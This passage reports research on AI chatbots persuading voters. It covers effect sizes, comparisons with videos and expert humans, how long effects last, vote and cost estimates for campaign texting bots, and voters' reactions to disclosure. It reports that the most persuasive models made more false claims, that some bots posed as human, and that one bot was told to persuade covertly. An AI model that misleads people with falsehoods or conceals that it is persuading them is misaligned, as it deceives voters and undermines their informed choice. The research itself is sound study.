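In most of these studies, people rate how strongly they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Some chat with an AI that argues for the statement, while a control group does not. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

An effect of 10 points means that the average rating moved by 10 points, not that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved from 40 to 50, or one person in five might have moved by 50 points while the rest didn't change. If a conversation raises a voter's rating of Ana Ruiz, the invented candidate, from 15 to 25, the voter likes Ruiz a little better but will almost certainly still vote for someone else.

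A few studies instead report the share of people who support a policy, so an effect of 10 percentage points means 10 more supporters in every 100 people. The two kinds of figures are not directly comparable, though researchers call both percentage points.

### Conversation against a single message

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, in which 76,977 UK adults chatted with one of 19 LLMs. The researchers told the model in each conversation to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

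Some participants read a 200-word argument instead of talking with an AI model. A message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.94 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 points more. The conversations were therefore about 50% more effective than the messages.

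That is encouraging for a campaign that wants to replace one-way mass texts with a bot. However, nine minutes of conversation contain far more argument than 200 words, so the gain may come from the extra content rather than the back-and-forth. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Sample size may partly explain the conflicting results, since a three-point difference is easy to miss without thousands of participants.

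### Facts, training and personal details

The 2025 study also tested what makes a model persuasive by giving models one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest, "Be as persuasive as you can," produced an effect of 8.34 points. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence produced the largest effect, 10.60 points.

Some well-regarded techniques did worse than the simple instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences before making a case. Vendors of texting bots often talk about listening to voters, which may help in learning what worries them but was a poor way to change their minds in this study.

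The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasiveness of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across everything they tested.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a persuasive effect 1.59 points larger. Later training mattered more. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by more than three points.

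One training method worked especially well on models that anyone can download. A second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade the person most, and the software sent that one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. A texting vendor could do this without an AI company's permission. But it would need records of how much each conversation changed someone's opinion, and texting campaigns don't normally ask voters to rate their views before and after.

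Personal details made AI models more persuasive, but by much less than many people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained some on age, gender, party and similar information. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point, according to their manuscript accepted by *Science*. Argyle and colleagues also found that customized messages were not clearly better than generic ones.

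These results cast doubt on the value of giving a bot details from a voter file. Any chatbot already responds to what a person has just written, so knowing the person's age or party may add little. The results are less informative about using the data to choose a topic, because participants got an issue at random. The Ruiz campaign could use its records to text Dana, the invented voter, about the hospital instead of taxes.

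### The trade-off with accuracy

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the most false claims. Across the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker that the researchers had tested against professionals rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops.

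David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model required to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and starts using worse ones. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of this. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The researchers also estimated the effect of an AI that combined the most persuasive options. It would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

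A campaign texting bot that keeps to approved material has fewer facts to offer than the models in these experiments, which should make it more accurate and probably less persuasive. A campaign that cared only about persuasion would therefore have a reason to let the bot use everything the model learned in training, but that would bring back the risk of invented endorsements and promises.

### Dialogues with voters in three countries

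Lin and colleagues tested conversations about real candidates in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans rated Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in late summer 2024, then chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported one of them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in the same journal, puts the average shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100. The bots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality.

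Most of the movement came from people who started out on the other side. Press accounts differ on who moved most. Science News reported that Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 toward Harris. The Star's *Studies* (2025), an AFP report, said that Trump supporters moved almost four points toward Harris. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* also highlighted Trump supporters who became more favorable to Harris, so AFP's version seems more likely to be right.

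The effects were larger when Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Opponents of the bot's candidate moved by about 10 points. The largest shift came in a smaller test in which about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, according to Scientific American.

A likely reason for the small American effect is that nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump, while few people have one about psychedelics policy. If so, a bot may persuade more voters in a race like Wisconsin's, where many knew little about either judge, though nobody has tested this with a texting bot.

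After the conversations, roughly 10% of the Canadians and Poles and 4% of the Americans said in a survey that they now planned to vote differently, according to figures from Rand in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The researchers did not observe anyone's vote.

The bots made inaccurate claims here too, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. Bots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Still, bots that could not use evidence were less persuasive.

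### Chatbots against campaign videos

Early results suggested that chatbots persuade people no better than the ads campaigns already buy. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Among 5,198 participants, the two had nearly identical effects. A second experiment with a newer Claude model and ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign ads also found no advantage for the chatbot.

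In the first experiment, half of the chatbots claimed to be human and half introduced themselves as AI. The two groups were equally persuasive right after the conversation and five weeks later. If a disclosure law makes a campaign admit to using a bot, the campaign may therefore lose little persuasive power in the conversations that take place. The test can't show whether disclosure would lead fewer people to start a conversation, because the participants had already agreed to chat. It also didn't include bots that posed as a candidate.

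By 2026 the comparison with video had changed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported two experiments with 19,145 people and seven newer models, and measured the share of people who supported a policy. In the first, the chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

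The chatbots also argued against a higher minimum wage and shifted opinion by 13.6 points. The matching video failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points using results from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. This comparison is weaker evidence than the immigration result because the two groups did not take part in the same experiment.

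The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because a minute of video contains perhaps 150 words, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600. That is a real difference between the two products, but the comparison doesn't show that an AI would persuade people better than a person given the same amount of time.

The models differed from one another in a fairly steady order. In the second experiment, in November 2025, the researchers pooled results across both issues:

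| Model | Increase in people taking the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 points |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points |

The pooled estimates are imprecise, but the order was the same on both issues. All four models did better when they argued for the liberal position, which could be due to the models, the participants or the issues.

In the study, the same instruction to use facts that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and figures were not more persuasive. Shifts were larger when the bot suggested concrete actions, such as calling a representative, and smaller when it rebutted people directly. These patterns are only correlations. A bot may, for example, propose a phone call mainly to people who already seem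 to agree.

### AI against expert persuaders

Campaigns use bots to replace volunteers and paid staff, so comparing an AI with people is more relevant to their choice than comparing it with a video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets. In the first three, participants discussed UK policies by text and did not learn whether their partner was a human or an AI.

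The human persuaders had strong incentives. The researchers chose the "selected laypeople" through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 contestants. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who typically had 10,000 career conversations behind them, earned £140 an hour.

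| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes, compared with a nonpolitical chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters had eight hours to practice against the AI that had beaten them, study their old conversations, and see what it would have written in their place. They then used about 50% more factual claims, but they improved by only one point, which could have been chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI.

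The experiments put people at a disadvantage that real campaigns avoid. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign volunteer can paste an approved answer in seconds. The experiments also tested only text, and the canvassers may have been better at talking than typing.

### The test of length and speed

The AI wrote replies of 294 words on average and began sending them in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test whether these differences explained the gap, the researchers made some of the AI models write about as much as a debater and wait about as long before replying.

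The slowed AI had no measurable advantage over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The slowed AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one. The restriction did not shorten the conversations, which still lasted more than six turns.

The researchers' explanation is that responding faster and at greater length lets a persuader make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed opinions more. People rated the restricted AI's arguments as much weaker and said they learned much less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them were also lower, but by only about half as much.

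This is good evidence that output affects persuasion, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the restriction changed length and speed together and the researchers did not assign claims at random. People may also have found a long, instant reply impressive or been too overwhelmed to argue with it. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

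A 294-word reply sent as an ordinary text would be about 1,700 characters, or 11 segments, and would cost around 17 cents at the price Scale to Win advertised in 2024. Few people want a text that long. The sample reply to Dana about the emergency room has 27 words, half as many as the debaters wrote. A bot that keeps its texts that short would probably lose most of the advantage over experts found in these experiments.

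A texting bot could still do better than many volunteers. The restricted AI matched coached champions, who were about twice as persuasive as random laypeople. But a 27-word reply is shorter than any the researchers tested, so how much of that advantage would remain is a guess.

### Signing and giving

Campaigns usually want people to do something, which takes more effort than holding an opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a nonpolitical conversation.

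The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best approaches for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Letting the model choose from all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a modest link.

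They also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. For Ruiz, that suggests using two bots, one to give undecided voters reasons to support the hospital plan and another to help supporters arrange to get to a town hall.

In the fourth experiment of the contest with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity. Compared with a nonpolitical chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

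A threefold advantage over professionals is striking, even with small stakes. But the participants had just received the pound from the researchers and could give it away with no effort. Persuading a stranger by text to give $40 of their own money is much harder.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 UK study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained among US voters after a similar period. In the first video experiment, more than half of Claude's effect on an overall index of immigration attitudes remained after five weeks, and the video's effect persisted equally well.

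In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the contest with experts. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and people who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't, although similar shares of the AI and human groups responded.

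The effect on giving did not last. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

These figures suggest that a bot's timing matters. If a text conversation in May shifted a voter's opinion, probably little of the shift would remain by November. The effect of a conversation in the last three weeks before an election, when Defend Our Courts ran its program in Wisconsin, would have less time to fade. A bot can also resume a conversation later, but these experiments did not establish whether repeated chats sustain or increase the effect.

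Some fading is normal for any kind of persuasion. Part of the effect lasts for months, which is evidence against a common criticism of such studies, that participants just say what they think the researchers want to hear. People are unlikely to still be doing that in a new survey half a year later.

### Why paid participants differ from voters

Nearly all the participants in the UK experiments came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. In the contest with experts they earned about £12 an hour, and the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. They had set aside the time and expected to read what their partner wrote, unlike someone who gets a campaign text in a supermarket.

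Participants in the 2025 UK study could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they averaged seven, which is some evidence that they did not stay only for the money. Even so, they had chosen to join a study and then happened to find the conversation interesting. Voters also choose whether to reply to a campaign's bot, and those who do may be unusually curious, lonely or angry. It isn't clear whether that makes them easier or harder to persuade.

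Nature Asia pointed out that participants in Lin and colleagues' election study also knew the AI would try to persuade them. That could have made them more guarded than voters who think they are getting neutral information from a virtual assistant. Other differences probably make AI look more persuasive in the experiments than it would be in a real campaign. Vargiu and Nai note that people in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can avoid the ones they dislike. For example, Dana might get a text from Ruiz's opponent an hour later.

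To recruit people outside a survey site, Chen and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent about $200 to get 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. They then ran an ad offering $1 for taking part, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. That is close to the share of people who answered the bot in Wisconsin. Judging by the transcripts, the people recruited through Meta also seemed less willing to engage than the paid participants on Prolific.

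## From replies to votes

Conversations with Defend Our Courts' bot in Wisconsin probably gained Chris Taylor between a dozen and several hundred votes, in a race Taylor won by about 305,000. In a very close House race, a bot with an unusually high reply rate could in principle gain enough votes to change the result. Both estimates depend heavily on guesswork, because nobody appears to have published a randomized test of a campaign texting bot on real voters.

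### A rough calculation

The estimate multiplies five numbers: the number of people texted, the share who have a conversation, the share of those people who might still change their vote or aren't certain to vote, the effect of a conversation on them, and the share of that effect left on election day. For the House race, suppose Ana Ruiz, the invented candidate, expands her list from 40,000 people to 150,000.

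| | Wisconsin, low | Wisconsin, high | House race, low | House race, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People texted | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| People who converse | 5,000 (0.45%) | 10,000 (0.9%) | 750 (0.5%) | 7,500 (5%) |
| Share still open to change | 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Votes gained per 100 such people | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Share of effect left | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
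| Votes gained | 15 | 720 | 2.25 | 540 |
| Texting cost per vote gained | $2,250 | $48 | $2,050 | $11 |

The Wisconsin columns assume that either half or all of the roughly 10,000 replies became conversations. The last column uses 5%, the lowest reply rate in the range Vector Political reported. The share open to change is a guess. The high figure for the effect is the share of Canadians and Poles who said after talking to a bot that they now planned to vote differently, and the low figure is half the American share. About a third of the effect lasted a month in several experiments, so more than a third should remain from conversations in the last three weeks before the election. The costs use Scale to Win's 2024 price plus a cent per reply for the model, and leave out the vendor's fee.

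The low case is probably too low because it counts some resistance twice. Averages from experiments already include people who would not change their minds, and the low case then multiplies those averages by the share of people open to change. The high case assumes that people will vote the way they say they will.

Taylor's margin was too wide for any of these numbers to matter. They could matter in the House race, since Adam Gray won California's 13th district by 187 votes in 2024. But Ruiz gains 540 votes only if every assumption is favorable. With Wisconsin's reply rate and the other assumptions kept high, she would gain about 97. If she had to text everyone five times to get her 5%, each vote would cost about $44 instead of $11.

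### Attitude points are not votes

An attitude effect can't go straight into this calculation, because points of attitude change don't convert to votes at a fixed rate. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, the AI moved people by about 13 points on UK policy issues, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of those who had opposed a position ended up supporting it. Some of them might have switched after any conversation. In the experiment on Harris and Trump, attitudes shifted by 2 to 3 points, and 4% of people changed how they planned to vote.

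A voter who already supports Ruiz can also come to like her more without giving her an extra vote, and one who now favors her hospital plan may still vote for her opponent because of taxes. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants rose by about 13 percentage points after a conversation and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. They counted those 5 points as votes when estimating costs, a generous assumption for every method they compared.

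### What ordinary texts do to turnout

Researchers know much more about simple text-message reminders, because voter files show who voted. A campaign can text a random part of its list and compare that group's turnout with the turnout of the rest.

The largest published test of texts to voters covered about 7.1 million people before the 2018 midterms. The texts, sent by the nonprofit Vote.org, raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* seems to describe the same program and gives an average of 0.26 points, or 17,586 additional voters. The effect was 0.42 points after excluding doubtful matches between voters and phone numbers, as well as messages that promoted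 only early voting, which had not raised turnout.

Some of the 16 tests are directly relevant to what a bot might do. Naming the candidates for governor worked no better than a standard reminder. Thanking people for being registered, and mentioning that whether they vote is public record, worked better in one test but not in a Mississippi run-off. Texts had no effect on turnout among people who were already likely to vote, with turnout scores of 70 to 80. Dana, the invented voter with a score of 58, is a more promising target.

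Texts also have less effect in elections that get a lot of attention. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalyzed 240 American experiments. Texts to strangers raised turnout by 0.58 percentage points in local elections, primaries and other low-profile contests, but by only 0.22 points in midterm and presidential elections. Only ten of the experiments tested such texts, so these figures are uncertain. Studies abroad found similar or somewhat larger effects. In Sweden, Lindgren, Nyman and Oskarsson measured an effect of 0.3 points among more than three million people in the 2019 European election, and half of that effect spread to other household members. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (2024) found an effect of about 0.9 points among Finns aged 18 to 29.

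Texts from friends may work far better than texts from strangers, including bots that sound friendly. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* estimated an effect of 8.3 points when users of an app texted people they knew, though the margin of error extended as low as 1.2 points.

These results suggest that the opening texts in Wisconsin may have mattered more than the bot's conversations. The message mentioned the election on Tuesday, so it reminded even people who never replied. If it worked as well as the average text in a quiet election, it brought out about 6,400 extra voters. If those voters split 60% to 40% like everyone else, they added nearly 1,300 votes to Taylor's margin. That is nearly twice the high estimate for the conversations, and Defend Our Courts could have gained those votes without a bot. The comparison is loose, since most of the tested texts were nonpartisan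 and many of the experiments are old.

### The price of a vote

VoteAmerica put the cost of each additional voter in 2018 at $85.69, or 22 cents per person texted. The cost was much lower in some quieter races. In a Georgia run-off that December, sending each person a single text cost $22.82 per additional voter.

Mann and Haenschen give no dollar costs for canvassing or mail, but the turnout effects they report allow a rough comparison. The table uses assumed costs of 60 cents for a mailing and $20 an hour for a paid canvasser who visits 15 homes an hour. For texts, it uses VoteAmerica's figure of 22 cents. "Social pressure" mail reminds people that others can find out whether they voted.

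| Method in a midterm or presidential election | Extra voters per 1,000 people targeted | Approximate cost per extra voter |
|---|---|---|
| Social pressure mail | 13.8 | $43 |
| Ordinary texts to strangers | 2.2 | $100 |
| Paid canvassing | 7.6 to 9.2 | $146 to $175 |
| Ordinary mail | 2.8 | $214 |

The canvassing figure assumes that someone answers at 25% to 30% of homes, and using volunteers would make canvassing much cheaper. Compared with these prices, a bot would be a bargain at $48 per vote gained and a waste of money at $2,250.

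Chen and colleagues estimated that persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote by chatbot and $100 by YouTube ad. Chatbots come out cheaper mainly because the researchers assumed that 100% of a chatbot's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life, but only 1% of an ad's, to be cautious about the ads. The 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked about ads gave a median estimate of 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. At 14% for both, an ad would cost about $7 per vote and a chatbot between $340 and $530. For chatbots, 14% is probably too low, since someone who chooses to chat is paying more attention than someone waiting for an ad to end. Still, the ranking depends on how much of a chatbot's effect survives in real life, which nobody has measured.

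### No field test of a texting bot

A few studies come close to a randomized test of a campaign texting bot. One, *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann 2020), studied Resistbot, a chatbot that people text to contact their representatives. In a 2019 election, reminders to vote, with polling places and hours, raised turnout among its users by 1.8 percentage points. That is a large effect for a text, but these people already used Resistbot, and the test measured the effect of a reminder rather than a long conversation. Resistbot paid Mann a small fee but had no right to review the paper.

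A test with a modern chatbot was less encouraging. Around the November 2024 election, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave Californians either BallotBot, which drew on the official voter guide, or an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions about ballot measures, but it had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or on which side they took. However, BallotBot was neutral, and the comparison group also got good information.

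The closest test from 2026 was in Brazil. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomized experiment, planned for the October elections, in which people who distrusted electoral institutions would talk with an AI over WhatsApp. The experiment measures trust in elections rather than support for a candidate, and its results do not appear to be out yet.

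In a vendor case study, Subtext reports that a "major D.C.-focused campaign" used IONCandidate to send nearly 71,000 texts. About 2% of people responded, fewer than 1% opted out, and nearly 14% of those who engaged became donors, making 115 contributions in total. If all of the roughly 1,420 responses counted as engagement, 14% would be about 200 donors, more than the number of contributions. The figures would be consistent if the 2% response rate included about 600 requests to stop, leaving about 820 people who engaged.

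Even with accurate counts, the case study couldn't show that the bot raised any extra money. Subtext mentions no comparison group in its announcement, and people who chat with a campaign are often the ones who would have donated after an ordinary text.

Election results are even weaker evidence. Taylor won by 20 points with a bot supporting the liberal side, and Ace Parsi lost in West Virginia with one supporting him. AI ads raise the same problem. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported after the midterms that James Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the candidates most often imitated in deepfakes. His win doesn't show whether the deepfakes changed his margin.

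A campaign could run a simple test of whether conversations with the bot affect turnout. Whenever a voter replied, Ruiz's software could randomly assign them to a conversation with the bot or a single message with a link. After the election, she could look up who had voted. With 10,000 people split evenly, the test could reliably detect a turnout difference of about 3 percentage points. Ballots are secret, so she would need a survey to find out whether the bot had changed anyone's choice. Testing the effect on everyone texted is much harder, because detecting a difference of a quarter of a point takes roughly 600,000 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if researchers adjust for past voting.

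### Why texting may weaken the effect

A bot's texts are short, and the AI in the contest with experts lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to match the length and speed of their writing. Voters can also stop reading at any time, and one who stops after two texts has read perhaps 50 words from the campaign.

The bigger problem may be who replies. In the experiments, opponents' views shifted the most, and the researchers could assign a bot to argue with them, which Ruiz cannot do. If her supporters are more willing to chat than her opponents are, most of the bot's conversations will be with people who already plan to vote for her. Ethan Porter, who researches disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage" outside controlled experiments.

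Some features of texting may increase a bot's effect on votes. Voters choose the subject, so the bot can address what they care about instead of an issue that researchers assigned. The messages also stay on voters' phones, where they can reread them on the way to vote.

### Where the bots could still matter

The best argument for the bots is that they cost little even if they fail. Ruiz's 150,000 opening texts would cost $4,500, less than many House campaigns spend on a single mailing. If a campaign already planned to send those texts, adding the bot would cost even less. Even a few dozen votes could then be worth the money if the vendor's fee is low.

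A few long conversations could also have an outsized effect. Vector Political's figures imply between 2,000 and 6,000 conversations of ten or more texts by July. At the high assumption of 10 votes per 100 people, 6,000 conversations would yield 600 votes across all the firm's clients, before any fading. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them through repeated use. But people who text a campaign bot for hours are either already very interested in politics or enjoy arguing with the bot, so they aren't typical undecided voters.

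Bots look more promising for raising turnout than for persuasion. Suppose Ruiz's 150,000 people are supporters who don't always vote, and 90% of those who turn out choose her. At the average midterm effect, ordinary texts would produce 330 extra voters and widen her margin by 264, more than Gray's winning margin in California. A bot might raise turnout further by telling people where to vote or helping them plan the trip. In the petition experiments, AI conversations produced signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, who is generally skeptical of AI texting, told Javaid that it might help with turnout.

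Small local races may suit the bots best. In a school board election, a candidate could text 8,000 people for $240. At the average effect for quiet elections, those texts would bring out about 46 extra voters. Conversations would add about 5 votes at Wisconsin's reply rate and the other high assumptions, or 29 if 5% of people conversed. Some school board seats are decided by fewer votes than that. Voters also tend to know little about the candidates, which leaves more room to persuade them. The other side may not be texting, either.

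### When both sides use bots

If Ruiz's opponent buys a similar bot, some of the persuasion should cancel out. A voter whom Ruiz's bot moves by five points may move back after texting with the opponent's. Participants in the main persuasion experiments heard from only one side, so those experiments don't measure how much persuasion would remain. Because the effects fade, the bot that texts a voter last could have an advantage. The campaign with the more persuasive model could also have one, and Hackenburg and colleagues worry that contests could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI.

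At the reply rates of 2026, though, few voters would talk to both campaigns' bots. If 1% of voters answered each campaign, and answering one made a voter no more likely to answer the other, only one in 10,000 would talk to both. Some people are likelier than others to answer any text, so the true number would be higher, but still small. Most voters would get twice as many opening texts. Mann and Haenschen explain that the 12th or 22nd contact of an election adds less than the first, so two campaigns that text the same people would each gain less than they would alone. A campaign might keep paying for a bot mainly because its opponent had one.

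Turnout efforts cancel differently. If both bots bring out their own supporters, the margin may barely change, but more people vote.

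## How voters and the texting industry judge the bots

People tend to dislike the idea of a campaign chatbot contacting them, but they may be no less willing to talk to one. In an experiment in early 2026, people in the US and the UK found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable than the same outreach by a person and thought worse of the organization behind it, but they were just as interested in taking part. The people who sell campaign texting disagree about whether bots should talk to voters at all, and most of them stand to gain from the position they take.

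### The AI penalty and the persuasion penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each country to name a political issue that mattered to them and then imagine that a campaign on the other side had contacted them. Each person read one of four short descriptions, in which either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot tried either to inform or to persuade them. To inform, the campaigner or chatbot explained the campaign's positions, answered questions and left the person to decide. To persuade, it used persuasion techniques and adapted its arguments to the person's views.

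Participants then answered questions on 7-point scales. The AI penalty is the change in the average answer when a chatbot replaced the human, and the persuasion penalty is the change when persuasion replaced information.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | AI penalty, US | AI penalty, UK | Persuasion penalty, US | Persuasion penalty, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
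| Threat to freedom of choice | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Distrust of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Interest in taking part | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.23 |

These effects are small to moderate. The AI penalty on acceptability was about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, which means that about 65% of people who read about a human would give a higher rating than the average person who read about a chatbot.

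People mainly felt pressured by attempts to persuade them, whereas they mainly saw using AI as the wrong way to run a campaign. The researchers think voters object to AI because they expect a campaigner to have convictions and answer for what they say, which a machine doesn't do.

The researchers predicted that the penalties for using a chatbot and for trying to persuade voters would reinforce each other, but they found no sign of this. In the US the two penalties roughly added up, so people rated a persuasive chatbot about 1.1 points less acceptable than an informative human. In the UK the combined penalty was smaller than the sum of the two on four of the six measures. Using a chatbot there raised people's intention to avoid campaigns by 0.67 points when the contact was informational but by only 0.32 when it was persuasive. The larger effect for informational contact is a problem for vendors,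 who like to present their bots as a source of information.

Interest in taking part averaged 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, below the middle of the scale. The researchers suspect that few people want to discuss an important issue with the other side, so a chatbot could do little to lower their interest further. But people who read about a chatbot were more inclined to block campaigns' messages or otherwise avoid them if the approach became common, a harm that a campaign could miss if it tracked only its reply rate.

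The AI penalty was generally larger among people who see AI as risky, and many American voters do. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 57% said that the downsides of AI outweighed the benefits. In the US the penalty also tended to be larger among people on the left, which could be a problem for Democratic campaigns such as Ace Parsi's. However, British participants who avoid political conversations were relatively more interested in talking to a chatbot than to a human.

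All of these people judged the chatbot from a paragraph about it, without talking to it. The campaign always disagreed with them, so a voter who already likes Ana Ruiz, the invented candidate, might not mind her bot. The persuasive version also openly described the persuasion techniques, which a real campaign is unlikely to do.

### Does admitting to being an AI put people off?

Andrew Missey of Convos told Campaigns & Elections that, anecdotally, some people are more likely to reply and talk for longer when they know they are texting an AI.

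The best recent test of disclosure is in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In July, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label saying they were chatting with an AI. A third saw the label and the bot's instructions, which were to persuade them without admitting it.

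The label alone had no measurable effect on people's opinions, their warmth toward the bot or their view of the campaign. The fuller notice cut the shift in opinion from about 13 points to 6.3 on a 100-point scale. It also led people to rate the campaign's methods about a third of a point less acceptable on a 7-point scale and raised support for penalizing the campaign by a similar amount.

The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group said so afterwards, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Labels seem to matter more when people can't tell whether something is AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) describes a study in which AI disclaimers lowered voters' trust in real and fake videos. A voter who gets a one-sentence text can't easily tell who wrote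 it either, so a label there could reduce the number of replies a campaign gets.

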